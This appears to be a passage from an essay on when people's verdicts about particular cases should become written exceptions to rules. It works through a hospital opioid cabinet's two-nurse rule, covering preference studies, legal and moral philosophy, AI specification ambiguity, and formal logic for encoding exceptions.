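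In principle, this process could easily turn random answers into exceptions. Suppose a principle gets three cases right and two wrong, and the two failures are due to chance. Take an irrelevant yes-or-no feature, such as whether the patient arrived after midnight, that is equally likely to be present or absent in each case. The chance that it is present in both failures and absent from all three successes is 1 in 32. With twenty such features, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 47%. If one does, a model that looks for an "unless" clause will find one that explains every case it has seen, even though the feature is irrelevant.

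Held-out tests can detect this, because an exception based on chance won't help predict choices that the model has not seen. Clifford and colleagues ran such tests on three datasets with six language models. They applied each list in two ways, by having a language model read the whole list and choose a response, and by taking a majority vote across the list's principles. The table shows the average percentage of human choices that each approach predicted correctly.

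| Principles and how they were applied | Training comparisons | Held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original list, read by a language model | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| Improved list, read by a language model | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Original list, majority vote | 69.5 | 60.7 |
| Improved list, majority vote | 70.2 | 64.6 |

With majority voting, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on the training comparisons and 3.9 points on the held-out ones. If the new method had mainly fitted noise, accuracy should have risen only on the training comparisons. With a language model, the gain was one point, well within the margin of error.

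Removing weak principles also improved the lists, so the researchers separately compared sets of rewritten principles with sets that had passed the same filter without rewriting. The rewritten sets predicted choices better. This is fairly good evidence that rewriting did more than fit the principles to random answers. It is weaker evidence about exceptions, because rewriting also made the principles clearer and more widely applicable. Researchers could test the exceptions directly by deleting the "unless" clauses and measuring accuracy again.

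A held-out test also can't detect a bias that the training and test cases share. Suppose a survey names every patient who is waiting for a dose and nobody else, and the names make respondents more willing to open the cabinet. The exception "unless the patient has a name" would predict new answers from the same survey very well. Exposing the bias would require held-out cases that are worded differently from the training cases.

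Even a sound exception may be too vague to use. With the improved lists, the language model and the majority vote reached the same decision only 78% of the time, up from 73% with the original lists. When two models both classed a principle as relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time, and rewriting hardly changed that figure. An engineer could not put a condition such as "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy" into the cabinet's formula until someone had defined it in terms of sensor readings or records.

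### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what they want a heart-transplant system to achieve, instead of asking for verdicts on cases. Each question showed the results of two hypothetical policies. In one example, the second policy led to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants, and the policies also differed in four other outcomes. Respondents picked a policy or said that the choice was too close to call.

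The 26 respondents, recruited through academic communities, answered about 40 questions each on average. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers, gradually narrowing down how much weight the person gave to each outcome. It assumed that people add up the six outcomes:

utility = w₁ × outcome₁ + w₂ × outcome₂ + … + w₆ × outcome₆,

where each outcome runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and the weights add up to 1. Years of life gained per heart had the largest average weight (0.37), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28) and the share of patients who get a transplant within a year (0.12). Transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match had a weight of 0.10, transplants for patients from poor areas 0.09, and short transport distances 0.04.

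The researchers then trained a program to maximise this average utility when allocating hearts. In a simulation based on records from April to December 2019, it achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years reached 92%, so most of the improvement didn't require detailed knowledge of people's values. The main advantage of the trained policy over the simple rule was that more patients from poor areas received transplants (66.2% against 60.8%).

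These percentages measure how well each policy serves the respondents' average weights. They don't show that the respondents would approve of the policy after seeing how it treats particular patients.

For the opioid cabinet, a hospital could ask staff to choose between two yearly outcomes: 40 long waits and one serious dosing error, or five long waits and three errors. Engineers would then look for the exception that comes closest to what staff want. Staff would compare totals instead of reading about Maria, so her name and central place in the story could not affect their answers. Nobody would have to guess which detail of a vignette had produced a verdict.

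A drawback of this approach is that it adds up outcomes, so a large enough gain in one can make up for any loss in another. With the average weights, an improvement in life years of one-tenth of the scale (0.1 × 0.37 = 0.037) slightly outweighs a fall of four-tenths in transplants for patients from poor areas (0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036). A respondent who thinks these transplants must never fall below some minimum can't express that view, and some people in the kidney interviews did reason with thresholds. Zilberstein and colleagues accept the restriction because they proved that, without an assumption of this kind, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

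The simple formula predicted people's answers reasonably well. The researchers asked each respondent ten further questions, and the formula, using that person's own weights, predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the researchers did not count errors on choices where the two policies differed by no more than 0.1 in utility. Most of the errors were on these close choices, where people also wavered in the kidney studies. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing. Language models that read those explanations predicted at most 79.2% of their answers, compared with 82.3% for the formula. That gap is only about four answers out of 130, but the explanations did not produce a large improvement.

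The method also assumes that people care only about the listed outcomes, not how the system achieves them. A nurse who believes that nobody should ever give an opioid alone cannot express this by comparing yearly totals. An optimiser might also get the best totals from a rule that opens the cabinet sooner for younger patients, because they survive dosing errors more often. Staff who chose those totals might reject the rule as soon as they read it, so the hospital would still have to show them the rule and some of the cases it covers.

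### Rules and verdicts from the same people

Public exercises on AI behaviour don't always collect both people's general views and their judgments of specific cases. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project that Bell and colleagues describe, participants proposed general principles and voted on them. PRISM, also from 2024, collected both. Participants first described in their own words how AI should behave, then talked to AI models and scored the responses.

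Bell and colleagues used PRISM's general statements, while Ghafouri and colleagues used its scores. Linking each participant's statements to their scores would show how often people score a response highly even though it breaks a principle they wrote. For example, one annotator gave scores of 63 and then 85 to a chatbot that agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. If that annotator had also written that AI should stay out of politics, the high scores might point to an exception.

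But PRISM's conversations were not designed to test participants' principles, so many principles would never come up. In a public exercise designed to test them, organizers would write cases that conflict with each participant's own rules, repeat some of the cases in different words, and then ask the participant whether to change the rule or the verdict.

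## Arguments over whether the rule or the case should give way

A participant who has to change either a rule or a verdict on a case needs a reason to choose between them. Stability isn't enough to decide, because the participant's agreement with the rule and their verdict on the case can be equally stable. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the rule or the verdict is more likely to be wrong.

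### What a general rule can miss

Aristotle gave the classic defence of letting the case override the rule in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws are general, but on some matters no general statement is always right. Lawmakers therefore settle for what is usually right, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. In an unusual case, a judge should decide as the lawmakers would have if they had been there. Aristotle called this correction equity. He compared it to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

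On this view, releasing Maria's dose could be faithful to the people who wrote the cabinet rule if they forgot about nights with one nurse. If they considered such nights and still chose "never", equity is no reason to overrule them. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also wanted laws to settle as much as possible in advance, because lawmakers have time to think, while judges decide quickly about people they may like or hate.

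Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, goes further than Aristotle and argues that whether a fact counts for or against an action depends on the other facts. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from a library. Severe pain is normally a reason to give an opioid, but if a large dose an hour ago did nothing, it may be a reason to look for another cause first. If Dancy is right, a rule that fixes in advance how much pain counts will sometimes be wrong.

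Critics reply that a longer rule could include the extra condition. Dancy's examples show that facts interact, but they don't prove that no rule could describe the interactions. An engineer doesn't start with the finished rule, though, and a verdict on a case may be the first sign that a condition is missing.

### How the case in view distorts the rule

Lawyers have traditionally praised judge-made law because a real dispute shows the judge how a rule works in practice. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), argues that the dispute may do more harm than good. Anyone making a rule has to imagine all the future cases it will cover, and a case in front of them leads them to imagine the rest as similar. People make the same mistake when they buy insurance just after a hurricane and overestimate the chance of another. Having to decide the case makes the problem worse, because judges want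 to do right by the people in court and tend to announce whichever rule does that most directly.

One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a libel case from 1964. The US Supreme Court had hardly considered libel before, and the plaintiff was a powerful Alabama official whose lawsuit threatened the civil rights movement. The Court made it very difficult for public officials to win libel cases, and no other country adopted its rule in the next forty years. Schauer argues that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule without those facts in front of them, though he doesn't claim that the rule was wrong. In another of his examples, from 1999, the Court tightened the standards for expert witnesses after seeing one who blamed a tyre's failure on its design, although the owner had driven on it until it was bald. The judges had no data on how common such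 experts were. Schauer admits that these examples may themselves be unrepresentative.

Much of the research behind this argument concerns how people estimate frequencies. Schauer reasons that the experiments already account for anything useful people learn from a vivid example, so seeing a case is probably harmful overall. That conclusion seems hasty. A homeowner learns little from last week's hurricane that isn't in weather records, but a respondent may learn for the first time from Maria's vignette that the ward sometimes has only one nurse. Schauer's argument is a good reason to distrust the respondent's sense of how often that happens, but a weaker reason to distrust the judgment that the cabinet should open when it does.

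Rules made without a case to decide can have the same defect. Schauer mentions Megan's Law, which followed the murder of a seven-year-old girl. Schauer and Zeckhauser say that notorious, unrepresentative events often dominate this kind of rule-making. The two-nurse rule may itself have started with one memorable overdose. If so, the hospital can't treat the rule as unbiased when it conflicts with a case.

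Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), accepts that judges have these biases but thinks traditional legal practice partly corrects them, because looking up earlier decisions and comparing the facts makes judges consider other cases. A hospital could do the same by comparing Maria's case with ordinary nights and past dosing errors before it writes anything. Sherwin still agrees with Schauer that judges should hesitate before changing a well-established rule for one sympathetic person.

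### Why a good rule sometimes gives the wrong answer

In many places nobody under sixteen may drive, although some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't. Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), uses this example to show that a rule is a generalisation that fits its purpose imperfectly. If people treat it as a rule of thumb and ignore it whenever it doesn't serve that purpose, it never gives them a reason to do anything they wouldn't otherwise do. It works as a rule only if they also follow it in some cases where it gives the wrong result, so one wrong result doesn't prove that the rule is bad.

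Schauer calls the position in between rule-sensitive particularism. Someone who holds it decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among those merits. A nurse who reasoned this way would release Maria's dose only if the benefit outweighed the damage to the ward's habit of checking.

Schauer points out that a rule that is right 99% of the time may be very good, yet people who see only the 1% of cases it gets wrong will want to change it. Suppose the cabinet handles 10,000 requests a year and the two-nurse rule gives the wrong result in 100 of them. If nurses deciding for themselves would be wrong 300 times, and the errors are equally serious, the hospital should keep the rule. But a patient left waiting in pain is likely to complain, while a patient whom the second nurse saved from an overdose may never know it. If a committee hears about all 100 wrong results and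 one in a hundred of the 9,900 right ones, it will see 199 cases, and the rule will have failed in about half of them.

This is a reason to prefer the rule to unrestricted judgment, but not a reason to reject a better rule. If an exception for pharmacist-sealed doses would prevent 40 of the 100 errors and cause five new ones, the hospital should add it.

### Adjusting rules and verdicts together

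Many philosophers think that neither the rule nor the case should automatically win. In 1955, Nelson Goodman described how people working in logic give up a rule of inference if it leads to a conclusion they can't accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics. He began with judgments that people make calmly, confidently and without a stake in the outcome. People then adjust these judgments and their principles until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

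Norman Daniels later distinguished a narrow version of this method from a wide one. In the narrow version, people only make their judgments and principles agree. In the wide version, they also consider relevant facts and theories, along with the arguments for rival principles.

A nurse could start with the rule "never release a dose without confirmation" and the judgment "release Maria's dose". She tries adding an exception for severe pain, but it would also release a tenfold overdose to a patient in severe pain. She is more certain that this would be wrong than that Maria's dose should be released, so she rejects the exception. She next tries an exception for doses that a pharmacist has sealed, under which Maria has to wait. For a wide equilibrium, she would also find out how often the second nurse catches mistakes that a pharmacist misses. If it happens often, she may drop the sealed-dose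 exception too.

R. M. Hare, Richard Brandt and Peter Singer objected that the result is only as good as the judgments people start with. If sympathy for the patient in view distorts all of the nurse's verdicts, a principle that fits them will just codify her bias. The same problem arose when people revised inconsistent answers.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can reply that psychological findings are among the facts people should consider. Someone who learns that naming patients changed people's verdicts about ventilators has a reason to distrust a verdict about a named patient. This reply is fair, but it covers only influences that people know about and agree are biases. Two careful people may also reach different equilibria, and the method offers no way to choose between them.

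### Discrediting a verdict by its cause

A debunking argument tries to show that a verdict deserves little weight because of what caused it. Applied to Maria, it has two premises:

- **Causal premise:** her name caused the respondent to say "release".
- **Moral premise:** her name is irrelevant to whether the cabinet should open.

Only a moral argument can support the moral premise, though an experiment can support the causal one. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki, 2018) stresses this point about the preference for helping identified people, which people must show to be a mistake before they try to correct it.

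Philosophers disagree about whether the rule or the case should give way. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that a limited AIDS budget should go to prevention if that saves more people than treatment, because statistical lives are as real as identified ones. Johann Frick replied that there are moral reasons to give priority to people who are already sick, even if fewer people survive overall.

Żuradzki tests the preference with an example in which five women are in danger. Without help, Alice and one of the other four will die. A rescuer can save only one of the two, and can't find out beforehand who the other woman is. Żuradzki rejects all the reasons that three philosophers have offered for saving Alice.

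| Philosopher | Reason to save Alice | Żuradzki's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Johann Frick | An action must be justifiable to each person on what is known beforehand, and only Alice faces certain death | Knowing someone's name or number beforehand is too trivial to matter |
| Norman Daniels | It is unfair to concentrate risk, and each of the others has only a 25% chance of dying | The same concern for fairness can favour unidentified people |
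| Caspar Hare | It is better to do something very good for one person than something fairly good for each of four | The reason applies only if there is no fact about which of the four would have died, and it is too weak to outweigh an extra life |

Żuradzki illustrates his objection to Daniels by changing the example so that all five people will die without help. The rescuer can save either Anthony or one of the other four, again without knowing which of the four it will be. Giving four people a 25% chance each looks fairer than giving Anthony the only chance, so Daniels' principle now favours the unidentified group.

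In an example that illustrates Frick's principle, a million children will die unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other protects 99.9% of children completely and fails in the rest, who die. Each child would reasonably accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death to avoid certain paralysis, so the principle favours the second vaccine, although about 1,000 children will die. But if a genetic test identifies those children beforehand, they have a much stronger complaint, and the principle favours the first vaccine. Żuradzki objects that the right choice would then depend on the price of the test and on whether officials want to know the result.

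These objections weaken the three defences but don't prove that identification is irrelevant. Some rely on judgments that the other side rejects, such as the view that public officials should always save the larger number. Frick also treats his principle as only one consideration among several.

The cabinet case is closer to the vaccines than to Alice's case. A patient who waits suffers a certain but limited harm, while an unchecked dose brings quick relief with a small risk of death. Frick's principle would support an exception if every patient would reasonably take that risk. Żuradzki also describes a rival view, that officials should choose as if they already knew who would end up worst off. That view would support waiting, because an eventual death is far worse than twenty minutes of pain. The two views therefore disagree about whether to allow the exception, and the hospital can't settle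 that by calling sympathy for identified patients a bias.

But none of these theories makes Maria's name relevant, because "the patient in bed 4" is just as identifiable and faces the same choice between pain and risk. The moral premise, that the name is irrelevant, is therefore fairly secure. The causal premise is weaker, because names have had little effect in most replications.

Debunking can also count against the rule. A respondent may have endorsed "never" only because the rule's wording omits the patients who wait, and that omission is as irrelevant to what the cabinet should do as Maria's name is.

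### Approving an act but rejecting the rule

Someone can accept both the rule and the judgment about the case without contradiction. *Rules that Bend without Breaking* describes a driver with a suspended licence who lives twenty miles from the nearest doctor. Her mother has a fever of 102°F, which is unpleasant but not life-threatening, and driving her to hospital would be quicker than waiting for an ambulance. The driver has strong reasons to go. But lawmakers may have conclusive reasons not to write an exception for such trips, because judges would sometimes misapply it and other drivers would take advantage of those mistakes.

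R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that people should choose their everyday principles by what happens when ordinary people accept them, including people who are rushed or inclined to make excuses. He thought someone with unlimited time and information might see that breaking a principle is right in a rare case and still not want to teach people a version of the principle that allows the exception.

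An exception for nights with one nurse could go wrong in several ways, even if releasing Maria's dose is right:

- **Error:** the cabinet locates the second nurse by her badge, which she has left in another building.
- **Misuse:** a nurse who steals opioids waits for a night alone.
- **Incentives:** managers have less reason to hire a second nurse once the cabinet works without one.
- **Public expectations:** patients can no longer count on two people having checked their dose.

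In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) discusses a related problem, that clear rules let people obey the wording while causing the harm the rule was meant to prevent. An exception creates another boundary for them to exploit. Sunstein still suggests letting officials and citizens soften rules rather than always follow them to the letter.

A person could approve of every correct release an exception would allow and still reasonably oppose the exception, because it may also allow wrong ones. Suppose an exception would correctly release 40 doses a year, with a benefit of 1 unit each, and every wrong release does 4 units of harm. The exception does more harm than good if it causes more than ten wrong releases a year. With 15, the net benefit is 40 − 60 = −20 units.

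These consequences probably don't explain every such pair of answers, since people still preferred the single decision to a very narrow rule and to one that would be cancelled the next day. The hospital could ask respondents whether they would accept the exception if the cabinet never misjudged a case and nobody could abuse it. Those who say yes have a practical objection that engineers may be able to address, while those who say no object to the rule itself.

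The driver can also break the law and hope for a lenient court, but the cabinet can't depart from its formula. Anyone who wants Maria to get her dose without a written exception therefore needs to say who should be able to override the cabinet.

### Whether the exception was always part of the rule

In the online essay *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, Said Achmiz argues against keeping a rule while making an exception to it. His example is someone who has sworn off cookies and then finds the best ones in the state. If eating them is legitimate, he argues, the person's real rule was always the ban plus whatever makes an exception legitimate. The person should therefore replace the stated rule with one that covers the new case. If they aren't prepared to do that, Achmiz concludes, the exception can't have been very compelling.

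This is literally true of a formula, because the cabinet applies only the exceptions written into it. It is also useful advice for a survey, since respondents who want Maria's dose released should try to say which condition justifies releasing it.

But the driver's case shows that an exception can be compelling even when nobody should rewrite the rule. Achmiz could answer that there are two complete rules, one for what the law should say and one for what drivers should do. That is coherent, but then a respondent's rule for nurses may differ from their rule for the cabinet.

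The argument also assumes that people have standards for legitimate exceptions before they judge a case. Respondents who form their verdicts on the spot may have no hidden rule for a researcher to find.

### The same dispute in AI training

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares AI models to judges. Both extend past patterns to new situations and need a way to choose when several extensions fit equally well. The essay relates two theories of judging to two ways of training AI.

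The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify existing law. The essay pairs this view with training a model on a written constitution. It pairs Sunstein's account, in which judges reason by analogy from earlier cases, with methods that give an AI system a collection of decided cases to follow.

Schauer's worry applies to such a collection because designers will probably choose cases that are difficult, and a system that learns from them may treat ordinary requests as difficult too. Sherwin's remedy would be to include many routine cases for comparison.

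Rachlinski, another legal scholar who replied to Schauer, describes courts as building law from the bottom up, one dispute at a time, and legislatures as building it from the top down. The hospital is in the legislature's position, even if it learns from cases, because a verifier needs the complete formula for the cabinet's rule before the first patient arrives.

That removes an option judges have. Sunstein points out that judges can agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Suppose one panel member would release Maria's dose because of her pain, and another because patients shouldn't suffer for the hospital's staffing problems. A court could decide her case without settling that disagreement. But the engineer has to know what the cabinet should do the next time a patient is in mild pain and only one nurse is on duty at night, and the two reasons lead to different answers.

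## Deciding which exceptions to write into a specification

Someone has to write the verdict on Maria as a clause before the hospital can decide whether to change the cabinet's formula. A reasonable first draft would let the cabinet release a dose without a second nurse's confirmation if the patient's pain score is at least 8 out of 10 and no second nurse can arrive within fifteen minutes.

### Five tests for a candidate exception

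The experiments on names, repetition, rules and revision suggest five ways to test such a clause.

| Test | What the hospital does | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Vary irrelevant details | Shows some staff a named patient and others an unnamed one, and changes the order of the options | The presentation produced some of the support, so only the plainest version should count |
| Ask again later | Puts the same case to the same people some weeks later | Many people have no settled view or find the case close, so their vote can't decide it |
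| Restate the verdict as a general clause | Asks whether the cabinet should do the same whenever the conditions hold | People want this release but not this rule, so a person may need to decide each case |
| Show clause and case together | Lets people change either answer or rewrite the clause | The first answers did not survive comparison, and any rewritten clause is a new candidate |
| Try new cases at the boundary | Changes one fact at a time until the verdict changes | The clause names the wrong condition or leaves one out |

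This combination of tests is a proposal that nobody has validated as a whole, although researchers have studied most of the effects behind it separately. No study shows that exceptions that pass all five tests serve people better than exceptions chosen by a committee of experienced nurses. A hospital that tries the tests should set its pass marks before it sees any answers. Otherwise, it can nearly always find a test on which to reject an exception it dislikes.

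### A worked example

Suppose the hospital shows 200 of its staff the vignette about Maria and another 200 the same vignette about an unnamed patient. (All the survey figures here are invented.) Release gets 70% approval in the first group and 66% in the second. The 95% interval for the difference is

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.04 ± 0.09,

or about −5 to 13 percentage points.

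The interval includes zero, so the name may have made no difference. But it also includes 11 points, the size of the effect in the ventilator experiments, so the result doesn't rule out an artifact.

The hospital may not need to settle that. Approval when the patient is unnamed has an interval of about 59% to 73%, so a majority probably supports the release in that version. The hospital can rely on that version and ignore the one with the name. Other irrelevant details would need their own comparisons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, offer a systematic way to produce the versions to compare. They started with 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and changed the content while keeping the underlying moral conflict the same. They tested language models, so a hospital could borrow the method but not the results.

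Six weeks later, the hospital questions the second group again, and 16% change their answer. If everyone has the same probability p of giving their usual answer each time, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.16, so p ≈ 0.91.

The same 16% could come from a group in which 32% of respondents toss a coin each time and the rest never change their answer. Half of the coin-tossers change their answer, which makes 16% of the whole group. Half of them also approve in any given round, which accounts for 16 points of the 66% approval, so only 50% of respondents firmly want the release, 18% firmly want to wait, and the other 32% have no view. A third round of questions could not separate these two explanations, but a fourth could, because about 12% of the mixed group would split their answers two and two, compared with 4% if everyone were equally steady.

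A third group of 200 sees the unnamed case and the general clause on one page. Of these, 61% approve the single release and 57% approve the clause. The small gap is encouraging, since a large one would suggest that people wanted the release for one night only. But between 4% and 43% of the group could have approved the release and rejected the clause, because people who did the reverse would offset any share above 4%. The hospital should count those who approved only the release and ask for their reasons, since someone can sensibly approve of an act and oppose a rule that permits it.

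The interval for the 57% runs from about 50% to 64%, so the clause may have the support of only a bare majority, which seems a weak basis for removing a safeguard.

### Finding the condition and wording it

The hospital still has to find out whether Maria's pain, the long wait or both together justify the release. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, recommend pairing a case where a rule works with a similar case where it fails, then refining the pair until only one relevant fact differs. For example, a customer-service rule to show empathy before discussing a solution fails when a customer just wants to know the size of a refund, so the fact missing from the rule is what kind of help the customer needs. Li and Zhao have not tested the method in an experiment, but it takes little effort to try.

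Suppose staff approval is 66% for severe pain with a long wait, 24% for a long wait alone and 12% for severe pain alone. Most staff then want the clause to require both conditions. The hospital can also vary facts the clause leaves out, such as an opioid dose an hour earlier or a recorded allergy. If approval falls to 15% when the patient's record shows an allergy, the clause needs a further condition. The hospital should then check the revised clause on new cases, because a condition chosen to fit a few verdicts may fit them by chance.

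Staff may also approve the same wording but understand it differently. For example, they may disagree about whether a nurse on her break "can arrive within fifteen minutes". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this ambiguity in 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five language models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models tended to read rules broadly unless told otherwise. The cabinet would open more often under a broad reading of "emergency".

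He and colleagues also had a program rewrite five ambiguous rules. To score each version, they had one model read it in twelve ways, based on principles that judges use to interpret statutes. Disagreement among these readings fell almost to zero for some rules, including on conversations not used in the rewriting. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, but the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly obeys the new rule but arguably breaks the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a verifier would treat them as different rules. The researchers acknowledge that more consistent readings don't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

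The hospital could ask several nurses to apply the clause independently to the same 50 past requests. If the nurses disagree about a request, the hospital should ask the people who supported the exception what they meant before anyone revises the wording.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous principles from principles that contradict each other. In Maria's case, "relieve severe pain promptly" and "never release a dose without confirmation" conflict no matter how clear the wording is, so the specification has to state which one takes priority.

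### Writing the exception in logic

The original rule was G(release → confirmed). If "emergency" stands for a pain score of at least 8 with no second nurse within fifteen minutes, the rule and its exception become

G(release → (confirmed ∨ emergency)),

where ∨ means "or". Whenever the cabinet releases a dose, either a second nurse has confirmed it or there is an emergency. "Confirmed" has to refer to this particular dose, or yesterday's confirmation would open the drawer tonight. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a system that enforces similar rules on AI agents while they run, for instance by allowing an action only after a specific safeguard.

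The new formula permits a release without requiring one, so a cabinet that leaves Maria waiting still satisfies it. Respondents who answered "release" probably wanted more than that. A second formula can express the duty:

G((request ∧ emergency) → F≤2 release),

where ∧ means "and" and F≤2 means "within two minutes". Engineers should be slower to add this one, because a false emergency signal would then force the cabinet to open.

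Default logic keeps the exception in a clause of its own. In the notation of *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026), the rule is

hold ← request [unless confirmed or emergency].

Defaults can also carry priorities, with a larger number for a higher priority. A simple version for the cabinet, with a clause for allergies, might look like this:

| Priority | Condition | Command |
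|---|---|---|
| 1 | A nurse requests a dose | Hold |
| 2 | A nurse requests a dose and a second nurse has confirmed it | Release |
| 2 | A nurse requests a dose in an emergency | Release |
| 3 | A nurse requests a dose and the patient's record shows an allergy to it | Hold |

When two clauses give opposite commands, the one with the higher priority wins.

Statutes often have this layered structure, and Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) built the programming language Catala around it. Their main example is a US tax rule that exempts up to $250,000 of the gain when people sell their home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who used it in the previous two years. Catala lets programmers translate each paragraph separately, in the order the law states them. While translating French family benefit rules, the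 team found a bug in the official software. They designed Catala for laws that people can generally apply without judgment, such as tax and pension rules. A rule that depends on "severe pain" wouldn't meet that standard, though one that depends on a recorded pain score might.

The exception gives the verifier more to check. Originally, it only had to show that every release has a confirmation. Now it has to show that every release has either a confirmation or an emergency signal, and that clauses with the same priority never give opposite commands. It should also show that the hospital's own software can't create an emergency. For example, the program that assigns nurses could create one by sending the second nurse across the site.

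The cabinet's commands depend on four yes-or-no facts (confirmation, severe pain, a second nurse nearby and an allergy), so a tool can check all sixteen combinations. Doing so shows that the table mistakenly ranks the allergy clause above confirmation too, so the cabinet would hold a dose that two nurses had checked, even if they knew the allergy record was wrong. Moving confirmation to priority 4 fixes this. Larger sets of exceptions are harder to check. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a testing tool for Catala programs, explains that verification tools must be able to reason efficiently about defaults.

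The hospital shouldn't expect its staff to catch such mistakes by reading formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether temporal-logic specifications guaranteed that a team would win a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time. Always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because about half of the specifications were valid. When a specification left open a way to lose, people were more often wrong than right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

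People also make mistakes when writing formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found in *Little Tricky Logic* that people made the most errors when translating English into temporal logic, and that researchers in the field made errors similar to learners' errors. It would be safer to show staff what the cabinet would do in particular cases, including some where it would release the wrong dose.

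### Ranking whole rules

Engineers who work on self-driving cars have tried ranking rules instead of listing exceptions. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) assumes that a car may sometimes have to break a rule to follow a more important one. Each rule therefore has a measure of how badly the car has broken it, and the rulebook ranks the rules by importance, although it can leave some pairs unranked.

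In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules in this form and compared most of them with people's choices between pairs of possible routes. To keep the ranking manageable, they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. The rulebook matched people's preferences 81% of the time, which is close to the limit because individual annotators typically agreed with the overall preference only about 84% of the time.

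Changing the ranking to suit each traffic scenario raised agreement to 85–86%. Chang and colleagues seem to have scored these rankings on the same judgments they used to choose them, so part of the gain may be chance. One scenario did suggest a missing condition. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep its distance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people cared about who had caused the lack of space, which the rules did not take into account.

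Agreement with people's verdicts on cases can't show which definition of a rule is right. In one test, the researchers made a small change to how the car decides whether another vehicle is in front or to the side. A different rule then determined the result in 251 comparisons, but agreement with people rose only from 81.0% to 81.6%.

The hospital would still have to choose a cutoff if it ranked the rules. If "relieve severe pain" outranked "get a second confirmation" and every minute of delay counted, the cabinet would release a dose without waiting for a second nurse who was two minutes away. To prevent this, the hospital would have to write the fifteen-minute limit into the rule about pain.

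### When the cabinet can't recognise an emergency

An exception can pass all five tests and still be unfit to encode. In the formula, "emergency" is a signal that the cabinet computes from badge locations and patient records. The verifier can prove that the cabinet responds to the signal as specified, but whether the signal is correct depends on the world model.

Suppose the cabinet handles 10,000 requests a year and 30 are true emergencies. Its detector recognises 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of other requests (its specificity).

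| | Detector signals an emergency | Detector does not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 true emergencies | 27 | 3 |
| 9,970 other requests | about 499 | about 9,471 |

The detector would signal correctly 27 times and falsely about 499 times, so only about 5% of its signals would be genuine. It performs this badly, despite looking accurate, because emergencies are so rare. For even half of its signals to be genuine, it would need a specificity of about 99.7%.

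If the second nurse would catch a serious error in one dose out of every 400, then 499 unchecked doses would let through about 1.2 such errors a year. The 27 correct releases would add less than 0.1. So about 95% of the added errors would come from releases that the exception's supporters did not ask for.

The verifier would not detect the wrong releases, because each one satisfies the formula. The hospital also can't easily add a limit on false alarms. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, explains that ordinary temporal logic can require an alarm to sound within a set number of steps but can't naturally cap the rate of false alarms over a period, which takes a language that supports counting and arithmetic. The hospital would also need someone to determine afterwards which alarms were false.

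### Encode, narrow, send to a person or leave out

Writing an exception into the specification unchanged makes sense if the cabinet can reliably detect when it applies and a mistake would do little harm. An exception for doses that a pharmacist has already checked and sealed comes close to meeting both requirements, because the cabinet can scan the seal and a second person has already looked at the dose.

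If the condition is harder to detect, the hospital can narrow the exception. The cabinet could page the second nurse and release a dose only if she doesn't answer and the original signal is also present. If the page is as accurate as the detector and their errors are independent, the cabinet would release about 24 doses correctly (0.9² × 30) and 25 wrongly (0.05² × 9,970). In practice, the errors would overlap, because a nurse who leaves her badge in another building may leave her pager there too.

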